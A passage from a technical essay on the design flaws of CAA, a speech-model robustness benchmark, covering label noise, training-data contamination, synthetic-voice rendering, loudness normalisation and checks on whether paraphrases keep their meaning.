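| No simple greeting or farewell | "Good morning, everyone, lovely to see you!" | Almost any polite reply is acceptable |
| No unfamiliar names, places or institutions | "Marjorie is furious with the Pelham board." | The model doesn't know who these people are |
| No professional terminology | "The defendant has filed an interlocutory appeal." | The reply tests legal knowledge |
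| No pronouns like "this" | "Did you really pay for this yourself?" | Nothing shows what "this" is |

"My landlord has raised the rent again" meets all seven rules. Yang and colleagues then filtered the transcripts further with GPT-4. They asked the model whether it could respond appropriately without earlier context. The prompt also repeated several of the rules in stricter form, barring all personal names and the words "it", "this" and "that".

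Lists of forbidden words are a crude way to find lines that make sense alone. "I already tried the blue one twice" passes every written rule, but a listener can't tell what the speaker tried. "It's hard to sleep in summer" fails the GPT-4 rule, although "it" doesn't refer to anything the listener needs to know. CAA's own example "It just doesn't matter how I feel" also breaks that rule. In "They didn't take any of my suggestions", the listener has to guess who "they" are. A better check would be to show each line to two people and ask what it is about. If their answers differ, the line depends on missing context.

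The GPT-4 step has two further problems. Yang and colleagues say that they had GPT-4 generate responses and discarded lines for which it failed to give a reasonable one, but the prompt in their appendix is only for a "yes" or "no". A "yes" from the model is weaker evidence that a line is answerable than a reply that someone has read. The filter could also favour GPT-4o, a later model from the same company and one of the six under test, because it keeps the lines that GPT-4 marks as answerable. The size of any advantage is unknown, but designers can reduce it by using filter models from several companies and having people read the replies. They should also record how many lines each step removes, since a filter that rejects half of the candidates shapes the benchmark far more than one that rejects 2%.

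Even a perfect filter of this kind removes much of what makes dialogue difficult. About 42% of MELD's utterances have fewer than five words, so the length rule alone excludes at least that share. Poria and colleagues point out that "yeah", "okay" and "no" can express different emotions depending on what came before. Television characters also talk about things they can both see. In Lei and colleagues' tests, people answered 73.0% of TVQA's questions correctly with only the subtitles and 89.4% when they also had the video. The questions were designed to require both, so the gap is probably larger than it would be for ordinary questions.

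People who use voice assistants rely on context too. A caller booking a table might say, "No, the other one, but for Thursday." A model could score well on every CAA item and still mishandle that request. CAA's results therefore apply to short, self-contained remarks, and claims about conversation require tests that also give the model the earlier turns.

### When an emotion label is wrong

In CAA, MELD's emotion label determines the voice in both the clean and opposite-tone renderings. If a fifth of the labels were wrong, 24 of the 120 opposite-tone items would be based on the wrong emotion.

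Errors of this kind distort the result. Let $d$ be the average drop in reply quality for items with correct labels, $d'$ the average drop for the others, and $e$ the share of wrong labels. The benchmark then measures

$$(1-e)\,d + e\,d'.$$

Suppose the true drop $d$ is 0.5 points and $e$ is 0.2. If the mislabelled items show no change, the measured drop is 0.4. The error is larger if the designer has reversed the emotions, so that the "altered" voice suits the words and the "clean" one doesn't. Replies to those items might improve by 0.5 points, which would reduce the measured drop to 0.3.

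Nobody knows MELD's true error rate, because there is no independent record of what each character felt. The best available evidence is how often annotators agreed. Poria and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_c}{1 - P_c}.$$

Here $P$ is how often two annotators chose the same label, and $P_c$ is how often they would have done so by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. MELD's label counts suggest a $P_c$ of about 0.28, because so many utterances are neutral. With a kappa of 0.43, $P$ is about 0.59.

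This gives a rough idea of how many labels were contested. Three annotators form three pairs. All three pairs agree when the vote is unanimous, but only one does when it is two to one. If $u$ and $s$ are the shares of unanimous and split votes,

$$u + \tfrac{s}{3} \approx 0.59 \qquad \text{and} \qquad u + s \approx 0.99,$$

since all three annotators disagreed on only 89 utterances, which Poria and colleagues removed. The solution is about 39% unanimous and 60% split. So for more than half of MELD, one annotator in three probably rejected the final label. This estimate takes the final labels as a substitute for the individual votes, but moderate changes to $P_c$ don't alter the conclusion.

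A split vote doesn't prove that the label is wrong, because people can reasonably hear different emotions in the same line. For "Or, call an ambulance", the three annotators chose anger, surprise and neutral, so it is hard to say what the opposite emotion would be. Surprise is hard to pair with an opposite even when the annotators agree, because it can be pleasant or unpleasant, though MELD's annotators marked which applied.

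A label that fits the scene can also be wrong for the benchmark. MELD's annotators watched the video, but a speech model cannot see the actor's face. One utterance labelled disgust is "Great, now he is waving back". The actor frowns and speaks in a flat tone, but the words look cheerful in the transcript. The utterance has six words and no forbidden pronoun, so it would pass CAA's written rules. The "clean" version would then use a disgusted voice that clashes with the words, and the "opposite" version might use a happy voice that fits them.

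Such clashes can make an item harder before any alteration. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, measured the distance between the emotion suggested by the words and by the voice. In MELD and two other corpora, models that received the audio made more mistakes about the speaker's emotion when that distance was larger. The distance-based score agreed moderately well with human judgements (rank correlation 0.65), so a designer could use it to flag items for a person to check. It can't handle 536 of the 2,610 utterances in MELD's test set, because they contain no words from the emotion dictionary it relies on.

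One remedy is an agreement threshold, such as requiring four of five annotators to choose the same emotion. MELD is published with only the final label for each utterance, so a designer would have to collect new votes to apply a threshold. MSP-Podcast includes the individual votes. *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* measured how widely these votes were spread, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found values above 0.6 for 20.4% of the training utterances and 33.5% of the utterances in one of the test sets. The measure includes secondary emotions, so some of these utterances may express mixed emotions, but all of them are poor starting points for an "opposite" voice.

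*MSP-Podcast SER Challenge 2024* (2024), an entry in an emotion-recognition competition, handled disputed labels differently, by discarding the votes of low-scoring annotators and recalculating the majority. This can make some items usable, but it may also remove careful annotators who hear emotion differently from the majority. By contrast, six people supplied IEMOCAP's labels, according to *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025), so one person's habits can affect a large share of the corpus.

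The most direct remedy for a benchmark of CAA's size is to relabel the lines from audio alone. MELD's utterances last 3.6 seconds on average, so 120 of them take about seven minutes to play, and five listeners could label them all in an afternoon. They should hear the synthetic clean rendering as well as the original, because the model will receive the synthetic version.

The order of the clips should differ between listeners. *Affective Priming in Emotional Annotations and its Effect on Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) found that after giving an extreme rating, annotators tend to rate the next sentence closer to that extreme. If everyone hears a furious line just before a mildly irritated one, they may all rate the second line as too angry, and an agreement threshold won't detect the error.

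Annotators may not agree on new labels any more than they did on the old ones. EmotionLines, the text-only corpus from which MELD was made, had a kappa of 0.34. Poria and colleagues attribute MELD's higher kappa to the video, though they also replaced five crowd workers with three trained graduate students. If listeners often disagree without the video, the designer should replace the disputed lines.

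### Lines that models may already know

A model under test may have trained on the same lines that a benchmark takes from public corpora, because these corpora are also convenient for model developers. MELD and IEMOCAP are the two most common datasets for recognising emotion in conversation from several kinds of input, according to *Dynamic Fusion-Aware Graph Convolutional Neural Network for Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026), and Mozilla created Common Voice mainly for speech recognition. Companies rarely publish enough about their training data for anyone to check for this overlap.

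Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence of a related problem in speech recognition. In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, they tested 11 recognisers for signs of tuning to public test sets. Some reference transcripts in VoxPopuli, a widely used speech dataset, contain mistakes, and recognisers tuned to the dataset often reproduced those mistakes even though the speaker had said something else. They also silenced names and numbers in the audio to see whether a recogniser would still write them down, and checked whether it followed a dataset's preference between spellings that sound identical, such as "color" and "colour".

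Most of the recognisers, including several with very low published error rates, showed signs of tuning on at least one test. The study comes from Hume AI, a voice company that was introducing its own benchmark, and the detailed results cover only VoxPopuli. It tested transcription, so it doesn't show how much exposure to a test would raise scores for conversation.

It found that most of the suspicious behaviour disappeared when a generic synthetic voice read the correct words, which suggests that the recognisers were responding to the sound of particular recordings. CAA's synthetic voice removes that cue. But a model that has learned the scripts of *Friends* could still fill in a word that a car horn covers, so its score would reflect memory as well as resistance to noise.

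A designer can test for this by silencing one distinctive word in each line and checking whether the reply still refers to that word. Some words are easy to guess, so the designer should repeat the test on newly written lines and compare the rates.

If a designer has to use MELD, the official test set is the safest part to use, since a careful developer will have kept it out of training. IEMOCAP lacks this protection because it has no standard split into training and test sets, which *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) describes as the main obstacle to reproducing results on it.

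Ayllon and colleagues argue that test sets hidden from developers are now necessary, and a leading public ranking of speech recognisers has already added some. For a conversational benchmark, the private lines have to be new. Hiding a selection of lines from *Friends* would achieve little, because the scripts have been public for decades. The designer could commission original lines, apply the same selection rules to all of them, and randomly assign a third to the private portion, keeping lines from the same dialogue together so that the public portion doesn't reveal the content of the private one.

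Comparing scores on the two portions can also help show whether a model has trained on the public lines. Suppose models released before the benchmark average 3.9 on the public lines and 3.8 on the private ones, while a newer model scores 4.4 and 4.0. The gap is 0.1 points for the older models and 0.4 for the newer one. If that increase is larger than chance would explain, the newer model has most likely trained on the public lines or on something very similar.

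Private lines don't stay private indefinitely, because testing a commercial model means sending the audio to the company that runs it. The organisers therefore need an agreement that the company won't keep the files or train on them. They should also replace the private portion from time to time. Once they retire a set, they can publish it so that other researchers can check the earlier scores.

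## Rendering the lines with synthetic voices

CAA's designers had a recording of every line they chose, but they regenerated all 360 with a synthetic voice because some of the recordings were too hard to follow to serve as a baseline. If a model mishears the unaltered line and its reply scores 2 out of 5, an attack can lower that score by at most one point, so even a severe attack appears mild.

Some alterations need a synthetic voice because no recording exists of the actor saying, for example, "recommendations" instead of "suggestions". If the baseline were the actor's own reading, the baseline and altered files would differ in voice, pace and microphone as well as in that one word.

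### What "clean" means in CAA

Yang and colleagues used Microsoft's Azure text-to-speech service. They gave the 120 MELD lines an emotional voice that matched the corpus label and the other 240 lines a neutral one, even if a TVQA character had been shouting. If a model performs worse with car horns on MELD lines than on Common Voice lines, the cause could be the emotional delivery or the sitcom wording, and CAA's files don't make it possible to tell which.

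Azure may not have produced every emotion, either. According to Microsoft's *Customize voice and sound with SSML*, a guide to the markup that controls the voices, the service ignores an invalid style and speaks in its default neutral tone. The tones in Microsoft's *Announcing new voices and emotions to Azure Neural Text to Speech* include cheerful, angry, sad and terrified, but not surprise or disgust, two of CAA's six labels. Yang and colleagues don't name the Azure style they chose for each label. If they requested "disgusted" from a voice that lacked it, they would have got neutral speech with an emotional label. Anyone who reuses the files should listen for this.

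Yang and colleagues also made the speech slower and louder for clarity, though they don't say by how much, and checked the results by hand. CAA's "clean" speech is therefore unusually easy to hear. The altered renderings use the same careful voice, so CAA measures how the alterations affect speech that was easier to hear to begin with. A caller talking at an ordinary pace over the same car horn might get a much worse reply.

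Pace and volume also affect meaning. "I got the job" sounds reluctant when spoken slowly, and a loud voice can sound angry. A designer should start with the engine's normal rate, change it only for lines that listeners can't follow, and record each change.

### Producing and checking the renderings

The first step is to choose an engine, the software that turns text into speech. In *TTSDS2*, Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2025) had 200 listeners rate 20 open engines for naturalness on a scale from 1 to 5. Real recordings averaged 3.70, the best engine 3.41 and the worst 1.98.

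Commercial engines can sound more human than open ones. In *The State Of TTS*, Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues (2025) asked listeners whether each clip came from a person or a machine. Listeners judged recordings of professional actors to be human 70.7% of the time. They judged clips from two commercial engines, PlayHT (71.5%) and ElevenLabs (69.9%), to be human about as often, but clips from the best open engine only 50.3% of the time.

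Particular flaws matter more in a benchmark than general naturalness, because a skipped word changes the test item, whereas a slightly metallic voice is tolerable. Varadhan and colleagues asked listeners what had revealed that an open engine's speech was synthetic. Listeners cited inappropriate emotion for 11.4% of clips, mispronunciation for 9.8% and skipped or repeated words for 7.6%. The figures for commercial engines were 3.3%, 0.2% and 0.4%. Newer engines have appeared since these tests, so a designer should try several on the benchmark's own lines.

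The version of the voice also needs to stay the same, because a company can change a voice without renaming it. The sample request in Microsoft's *How to synthesize speech from text* uses a voice with "Latest" in its name. Microsoft also updated the quality and styles of one family of voices a few weeks after announcing it. The designer should render the clean and altered versions of an item together, save the audio, and record the date, voice and settings. CAA's released scripts let other researchers produce more samples, but a later Azure voice may not match the original files.

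If a benchmark uses only one voice, a model that happens to handle that voice badly will look fragile in general. For *CoSE-E* (2026), a benchmark of speech that mixes languages, native speakers picked ten voices across six language variants and tried them on the benchmark's own sentences. An English benchmark of CAA's size could use two female and two male voices, assigned at random within each emotion so that the angry lines don't all come from men. All renderings of one item should use the same voice, because otherwise the change of speaker becomes part of the attack.

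After rendering, a speech recogniser can check the words. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026), a study of how models use acoustic information, transcribed each synthetic reading and rendered it again until the WER was below 20%. The readings it kept had an average WER of 1.4%. The 20% limit is too loose for CAA's lines, which average about ten words, because a single error, such as a missing "not", gives a WER of only about 10%. For short lines, a person should listen to every mismatch and decide whether the voice or the recogniser made the mistake. The recogniser should also be different from any in the cascades under test. Otherwise, the check favours one of those cascades by selecting files that its recogniser transcribes correctly.

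People can check the whole set quickly. For *S³-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of spoken science questions, four listeners checked 100 renderings each and found four inaccurate ones in total. At that rate, 360 lines would contain three or four bad files. Playing all 360 files takes 24 minutes if each lasts four seconds, so there is little reason to check only a sample.

Listeners who can see neither the text nor the intended label should check the emotion separately. They choose from CAA's six emotions and neutral. If they guessed at random, at least four out of five would agree on the intended emotion for only about 0.2% of lines. However, they still hear the words, and some lines sound annoyed in almost any voice. The designer should mix in neutral readings of the same lines. If listeners choose anger just as often for the neutral version, they are responding to the wording rather than the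 angry voice.

Many renderings may fail this check. For *MultiVox* (2025), a voice assistant benchmark, ten raters scored how well each clip conveyed the intended cue, such as an emotion. Voice actors averaged 4.6 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for ElevenLabs and 2.4 for the open engine CosyVoice, so *MultiVox* uses actors throughout. Current engines may score higher.

A model judge is a poor substitute for these listeners. Ayllon and colleagues compared models' ratings of vocal expression with people's. The average correlation was 0.47 when the tests included lines whose text or instructions made the emotion obvious, but 0.25 when every test withheld or complicated that clue.

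The next step is to equalise loudness. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the sample values in the spoken part of a file, on a scale from −1 to 1. A simple measure of level, in decibels relative to the maximum, is

$$L = 20\log_{10}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^2}.$$

To bring the file to a target level $L^*$, the designer multiplies every value by

$$g = 10^{(L^*-L)/20}.$$

The calculation should leave out silences, because a long pause lowers the measured level and the software would then make the speech too loud.

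Clipping occurs when multiplying by $g$ pushes a sample beyond the limits of the file format. The software cuts the sample off at the limit, which flattens the peaks of the wave and makes the voice sound harsh. No sample clips if $g \cdot \max|x_i| \le 1$. If a file's level is −26 dB and the target is −20 dB, $g$ is about 2, so a peak of 0.4 becomes 0.8, but a peak of 0.6 becomes 1.2 and clips. The designer can fix this by lowering the target for the whole set, since turning down only that file would make it quieter than the rest. Keeping speech peaks below 0.5 leaves room to add noise or music that also peaks below 0.5.

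Equalising the volume removes a cue to the speaker's emotion, because angry people are usually loud and sad people quiet. If the adjustment is more than about 3 dB, the listeners should judge the emotion again. Yang and colleagues raised the volume but don't mention checking for clipping. If a clean rendering clipped, every noise and music version made from it would contain the same distortion.

The designer also has to log the sampling rate and file format. Microsoft's sample request specifies a 16 kHz MP3, which loses some detail to compression. For *CoSE-E*, the researchers saved uncompressed audio at 24 kHz. The log should include every later conversion, because the sampling rate limits which inaudible tones the designer can add.

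Some renderings will fail, and the designer should decide in advance how to handle them. In *CoSE-E*, native speakers marked each recording as valid or invalid and commented on the failures. The researchers then excluded an utterance if its rendering prevented a perfect transcript and another rendering could have allowed one. A simple rule would be to allow three attempts and then drop the item with all its altered versions. The designer should also publish the number of failures for each source and emotion. If 12 of 20 disgusted lines fail but only one of 20 happy lines does, the eight remaining disgusted lines are the ones the engine handled best, and they may not represent disgust in general.

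### How many real recordings a synthetic set is worth

A rendering can pass all these checks and still affect a model differently from a human voice. The most detailed recent measurement concerns speech recognisers. In *Synthetic Twins*, Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026) made several synthetic copies of each of 507 Turkish recordings from Common Voice, changing one factor at a time. They began with a stock voice from XTTS, an open engine. In later versions, they matched the speaker's pitch, cloned the speaker's voice from another recording, reproduced the recording channel (the original's frequency balance, background noise, loudness and MP3 compression), and matched the speaking rate.

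They expressed the quality of each synthetic set as its "worth", the number of real recordings that would estimate a recogniser's error rate equally well. Let $W$ be the recogniser's WER on all the real recordings, $W_S$ its WER on the synthetic set, and $\hat W(n)$ its WER on $n$ real recordings drawn at random. The worth is the $n$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat W(n)-W| = |W_S-W|,$$

with both sides averaged over recognisers. The XTTS stock voice missed the real error rate by 5.8 points on average. Nine real recordings drawn at random miss it by about as much, so the set of 507 synthetic files was worth about nine recordings.

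The table gives results for XTTS and a second engine, Chatterbox, using six recognisers. Agreement on hard sentences is a rank correlation, which is 1 when ranking the sentences by recognition errors gives the same order for real speech and the synthetic copy.

| Synthetic version | Agreement on hard sentences | Average gap in WER (points) | Worth (recordings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XTTS, stock voice | 0.38 | 5.8 | 9 |
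| XTTS, stock voice and real channel | 0.35 | 1.9 | 45 |
| XTTS, cloned speaker | 0.44 | 3.6 | 32 |
| XTTS, cloned speaker and real channel | 0.44 | 5.2 | 19 |
| XTTS, cloned speaker, real channel and speaking rate | 0.41 | 13.5 | 3 |
| Chatterbox, stock voice | 0.41 | 2.7 | 56 |
| Chatterbox, cloned speaker | 0.55 | 3.4 | 21 |
| Chatterbox, cloned speaker and real channel | 0.50 | 1.4 | 122 |
| The same 507 real recordings | 1 | 0.0 | 251 |

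Even the 507 original recordings were equivalent to only 251, because Tuncer and colleagues had selected them for how well they matched the speaker's voice rather than at random. The best synthetic set was equivalent to 122 recordings with six recognisers and 70 with all 19. The estimate of 122 has a wide 95% interval, from 49 to 239.

Cloning mainly improved agreement with real speech on which sentences were hard. The gain was clear for Chatterbox, from 0.41 to 0.55, but could have been chance for XTTS, whose clones sounded less like the speakers. Matching pitch alone didn't help. Reproducing the channel, by adding real noise and compression, mainly shifted the error rate. XTTS's stock voice was easier to transcribe than real speech, so this brought its error rate closer to that of real speech. Chatterbox's stock voice was already close, so the same treatment made it harder to transcribe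 than real speech and cut its worth from 56 to 26.

A third engine, VoxCPM2, shows why one measure isn't enough. Its clones had the best agreement on hard sentences, 0.62, but they were so easy to transcribe that the WER came out 10.2 points too low and the set was worth only three recordings. Conversely, a synthetic set that is too easy on some sentences and too hard on others can match the average WER by luck and be worth many recordings. Results for one corpus may also not apply to another, since Chatterbox's stock voice was worth 56 recordings on Common Voice but only eight on VoxForge, another collection of read Turkish speech.

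When Tuncer and colleagues rendered the same clones again with a different random seed, agreement on hard sentences between the two synthetic sets was only 0.69. A line may therefore seem difficult partly because of one unlucky rendering, so a designer should render some lines twice and compare the replies.

Slowing a synthetic voice, as CAA does, doesn't automatically make it clearer. In the speaking-rate experiment, matching each speaker's pace raised the gap in WER from 5.2 to 13.5 points, possibly because XTTS's speed control made the words less intelligible. CAA used a different engine, however, and Yang and colleagues checked its output by hand.

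Tuncer and colleagues tested speech recognisers on read sentences and did not test conversational replies. A conversational model can miss a small word and still answer well, or recognise every word but miss the speaker's anger. We therefore can't say that CAA's 360 clean renderings are worth nine recordings, or 122. Their reporting advice still applies, with reply quality in place of WER. Anyone who publishes results on synthetic speech should name the engine and voices, state whether they cloned anyone, and report how much each model's score differs on a small set of real recordings.

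Real recordings are especially important for voices that text-to-speech engines imitate badly. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026), a recogniser trained only on synthetic speech got 2.1% of words wrong on synthetic test clips and 16.4% on recordings of real children. Part of that gap arises because the recogniser was trained on synthetic speech. But even a recogniser trained on real children's speech made half as many errors on the synthetic clips (4.4%) as on the real ones (8.8%).

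### Recorded and synthetic questions for conversational models

There is less evidence for models that respond to speech. *VoxMind* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a spoken agent that uses software tools to carry out requests. People recorded 150 queries, and CosyVoice synthesized the same queries. The agent chose the right tool for 86.00% of the recorded queries and 93.33% of the synthetic ones. It also filled in the tool's settings correctly for 60.67% and 67.33%, respectively. These are differences of 11 and 10 queries.

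Liang and colleagues deliberately made part of the recorded set difficult, so human speech itself may not explain why the agent scored about seven points lower on it. The set had 20 queries with stutters, 20 with hesitations, 20 with background noise and 90 in normal speech. The synthetic set had no equivalent disruptions. If the agent did equally well on normal recordings and synthetic speech, with 84 of the 90 correct, it would have chosen the right tool for 45 of the 60 disrupted queries, or 75%, and the disruptions would account for the whole gap. Liang and colleagues don't report scores for the four groups, so readers can't check this. They also trained the agent on speech from CosyVoice2, a related engine, which may have given it an advantage on the synthetic set.

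*Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a study of whether audio models give in to misleading users, comes closer to a fair comparison. Three people each recorded the same 100 maths questions that a synthetic voice had read. GPT-4o-Mini-Audio answered 95.00% of the questions correctly with the synthetic voice and an average of 95.67% with the human voices. Qwen2-Audio, which CAA also tested, scored 47.00% and 49.00%. The type of voice therefore made little difference to these two models on plainly read factual questions. But maths questions have no emotion to convey, so this is weak evidence about how the type of voice would affect lines from MELD.

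Ordinary synthesis also leaves out some features of conversation. The listening comparison for *SpokenUS* (2026), a simulator of people calling for help, included transcripts of real calls read by a speech engine. The paper concludes that without special processing, these readings lacked the hesitations and emotional variation that the simulator adds. A model could do well on clean renderings and still struggle with a caller who pauses, starts again and sounds worried.

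### Keeping three versions of each line

A better design keeps the original recording of each line and its clean rendering, and adds a new human recording for a small subset of the lines. CAA already stores the originals, but Yang and colleagues report scores only for the clean and altered renderings, so the effect of replacing the actors and volunteers with synthetic voices is unknown.

The subset might contain 60 lines, 20 from each source, each read by three people. The readers should say the same words with the same intended emotion in a quiet room, and the files should go through the same loudness and sampling-rate steps as the synthetic ones. Actors would suit the emotional lines. Any recordings with stutters or street noise should form a separate group, to avoid the confusion in VoxMind.

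Let $q_O$, $q_H$ and $q_C$ be the average quality of replies to the original, the new human recording and the clean rendering of the same lines. Then

$$q_O-q_C = (q_O-q_H)+(q_H-q_C).$$

The left side is the total effect of replacing the original with a synthetic voice. The right side separates the effect of the original speaker and recording conditions from the effect of synthesis. This separation is approximate because the new speakers differ from both the original speakers and the synthetic voice.

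| Comparison on the same lines | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Original and clean rendering | Everything that changed when the synthetic voice replaced the source recording |
| Original and new human recording | The original speaker, acting, microphone and background sound |
| New human recording and clean rendering | Human and synthetic delivery under similar recording conditions |
| Two clean renderings in the same voice | Chance variation in synthesis, together with ordinary variation in replies |
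| Clean and altered rendering | The damage from an alteration to synthetic speech |
| New human recording, with and without added noise | The damage from the same noise to human speech |

The last two rows matter most for robustness, because a synthetic voice might raise every score by the same amount and still give the right estimate of the damage. Suppose a car horn lowers reply scores from 4.2 to 3.6 with the clean synthetic rendering and from 4.0 to 2.9 with human speech. The damage is 0.6 points for synthetic speech and 1.1 for human speech, so the benchmark understates the horn's effect for real callers by 0.5 points. If the gap is larger than chance would explain, the designer should report the human result beside the synthetic one and record more human speech for that attack category.

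## Changing the words or the tone of voice

CAA's word changes test whether a model answers a remark equally well when the speaker phrases it slightly differently. Its tone changes keep the wording but alter how the speaker sounds. Both require synthesizing the line again, and both can change more than the designer intended. A new word can alter the sentence's meaning, and a new emotion usually alters the speed, pitch and loudness of the speech.

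### Three ways to change the words

Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 each transcript with instructions for three rewriting methods and asked it to apply one. Synonym substitution replaces a key word, reordering moves words around, and minimal token variation alters small words and contractions such as "didn't" or "won't". The prompt told GPT-4 to preserve the meaning and tone. The paper describes manual checks of the clean audio but not of the rewritten sentences.

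Each method can go wrong in its own way. Apart from the "suggestions" line, which is CAA's, these examples are invented:

| Method | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "They didn't take any of my suggestions" → "They didn't take any of my recommendations" | "I'm mad about my new flat" → "I'm angry about my new flat" |
| Reordering | "I'm usually exhausted after work" → "After work I'm usually exhausted" | "Only my brother knows that I lost my job" → "My brother only knows that I lost my job" |
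| Minimal change | "I do not trust my new dentist" → "I don't trust my new dentist" | "My manager didn't pay me for overtime" → "My manager doesn't pay me for overtime" |

In the last pair, CAA's change from "didn't" to "doesn't" again turns a single event into a habit. A good reply to the second sentence might be a question about the contract's overtime terms. The swap can also break the grammar, as in the line about suggestions, where it would produce "They doesn't take". It is reasonable to test whether a model can handle slips of the tongue, but the ungrammatical files need a separate label from the paraphrases.

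CAA's scoring adds to the problem because the model judge receives only the original sentence. If the tested model hears "doesn't pay" and sensibly discusses the contract, the judge compares that reply with "didn't pay" and may mark it down. The judge should receive the sentence that the tested model heard.

Replacing a word, even with a perfect synonym, requires a new reading of the sentence, which may stress different words or pause in a different place. CAA's printed example adds an exclamation mark as well as a synonym, and some voices read an exclamation mark more forcefully. The designer should keep the punctuation fixed and also generate a second reading of the original sentence. If replies to the two readings of the original differ as much as replies to the original and the paraphrase do, there is no measurable harm from the new word.

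It also helps to send both sentences to the same model as text. If the reply gets worse by the same amount, the problem is the phrasing rather than the speech.

### Asking readers whether the meaning survived

Three people who had no part in writing the changes can check the pairs. They should see the two sentences in random order, without knowing which is the original, and answer two questions:

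- Could one of these be true while the other is false?
- Would any good reply to one suit the other equally well?

The second question covers requests, which aren't true or false. It also catches pairs that describe the same facts but call for different replies.

A pair stays in the invariance test only if all three readers answer "no" and then "yes". If all three agree that the meaning has changed, the designer can move the pair to a sensitivity test and ask the readers what each reply should contain. The designer discards the remaining pairs, though they might allow one attempt to replace each. Twenty extra pairs with known answers, such as sentences that differ only by a "not", will expose a reader who isn't paying attention. At 20 seconds a pair, 380 pairs take each reader about two hours.

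Requiring all three to agree is strict, but it removes far more bad pairs than a majority vote. Suppose that 300 of CAA's 360 pairs keep their meaning and 60 don't, and that each reader approves 95% of the good pairs and mistakenly approves 20% of the bad ones. If the readers' mistakes are independent, the expected results are:

| Rule | Good pairs kept | Bad pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| One reader approves | 285 | 12 |
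| Two of three approve | 298 | 6 |
| All three approve | 257 | Fewer than 1 |

Real readers tend to overlook the same things, so more bad pairs would get through than this. Losing about 40 good pairs is still acceptable, because GPT-4 can write more paraphrases in minutes, while a few paraphrases that change the meaning can cause a drop in scores that looks like fragility.

### Voices and music with the opposite emotion

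Yang and colleagues give one example of a reversed emotion in CAA's opposite-tone files, anger to happiness, and don't list the opposites they used for the other five labels.

Some of those labels have no obvious opposite. Psychologists often rate emotions by valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how energetic it is). Anger is unpleasant and energetic, so its opposite could be excitement, which differs only in valence, or contentment, which differs in both. Surprise can be pleasant or unpleasant, so it has no fixed valence to reverse. The opposite of disgust might be delight, affection or approval, which sound quite different from one another.

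The choice of voice affects what the test measures, because a sad voice is usually slow and quiet and a happy one faster and louder. If a model replies better to the happy version, it may have recognised the happiness or just heard the words more clearly. A designer who wants opposite emotions should use only anger, sadness and joy, publish the pairings, and check that listeners can follow the words equally well in each voice. A better option is to render every line in the same few voices, as one of the studies below does.

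Reversing the tone can also produce speech nobody would expect to hear. The TWIN-SER benchmark, from *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026), gives its conflicts between tone and words plausible settings. In one, a soldier records a last message to his parents before a suicide mission, and his voice shakes with terror although his words are loving. Writing a situation like this for each line takes more work, but it helps raters decide what a good reply would be. The designer should drop any line if nobody can think of a situation in which a person would say it that way.

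The music in CAA's opposite-music files conveys an emotion, but it can also cover parts of words. In the paper's sample replies to "It just doesn't matter how I feel" with music playing, SpeechGPT returned an empty reply, and SALMONN answered that the speaker's question was "not provided in the given information". Neither reply looks like a misjudgement of mood, which suggests that the real problem was sometimes that the music covered the words.

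To separate the effect of added sound from the effect of clashing moods, the designer needs a version with music that matches the speaker's mood, played at the same volume. For example, if replies to a set of sad lines average 4.2 without music, 3.7 with sad music and 3.6 with cheerful music, then adding sound lowers the score by 0.5 points and the clash of moods lowers it by only another 0.1. The tracks should also have similar instruments and pace, since a drum kit masks different speech sounds than a slow piano does.

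### What CAA's ratings show about words and tone

These are the average coherence ratings from CAA's model judge:

| Model | Clean | Changed words | Opposite tone | Opposite music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | 2.39 | 1.76 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| SALMONN | 2.13 | 1.98 | 2.14 | 1.93 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 3.46 | 2.90 | 2.71 | 2.85 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 3.50 | 3.05 | 3.08 | 3.24 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.58 | 3.15 | 3.30 | 3.32 |
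| GPT-4o | 4.45 | 3.94 | 4.35 | 4.43 |

Every model did worse with changed words. The paper gives only one average for all 360 word changes, so we can't tell whether harmless synonyms or changed tenses caused the drop. GPT-4o's score fell by half a point with changed words and hardly at all with tone or music. There are several reasons to doubt that this shows good resistance to emotional attacks.

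The paper reports a single clean score for each model, but the tone and music files exist only for the 120 *Friends* lines from MELD, so the correct baseline for them is the clean score on those same lines. GPT-4o averaged 4.35 with the opposite tone. That is a drop of 0.25 points if its clean average on those lines was 4.60, but a slight improvement if it was 4.30.

The judge also didn't know what emotion the voice had conveyed, so a model with no sense of tone could still score well.

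Readers also can't infer much from the fact that the replies changed. When a sad voice said "It just doesn't matter how I feel", GPT-4o replied that the speaker sounded a bit overwhelmed. When the voice had the opposite emotion, GPT-4o began, "Oh, it definitely matters how you feel!" But it also began, "Oh, but it does matter!" when the voice kept its original tone and only "just" became "simply", so the livelier reply evidently didn't depend on the livelier voice.

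The averages show the same pattern. Yang and colleagues measured how similar GPT-4o's replies to the altered files were to its replies to the clean ones, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.39 for all three changes: different words, opposite tone and opposite music. GPT-4o may simply have phrased its replies differently each time, and that variation can't be subtracted without a baseline from repeated runs on the same files.

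### Whether models follow the words or the voice

In a matched-text comparison, the same words are spoken in different ways, so a difference in the model's answers has to come from the delivery or from chance. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses this method in part of its benchmark, LISTEN. Actors say emotionally neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", in different emotions. The model receives the transcript, the recording or both, and picks the speaker's emotion from a list.

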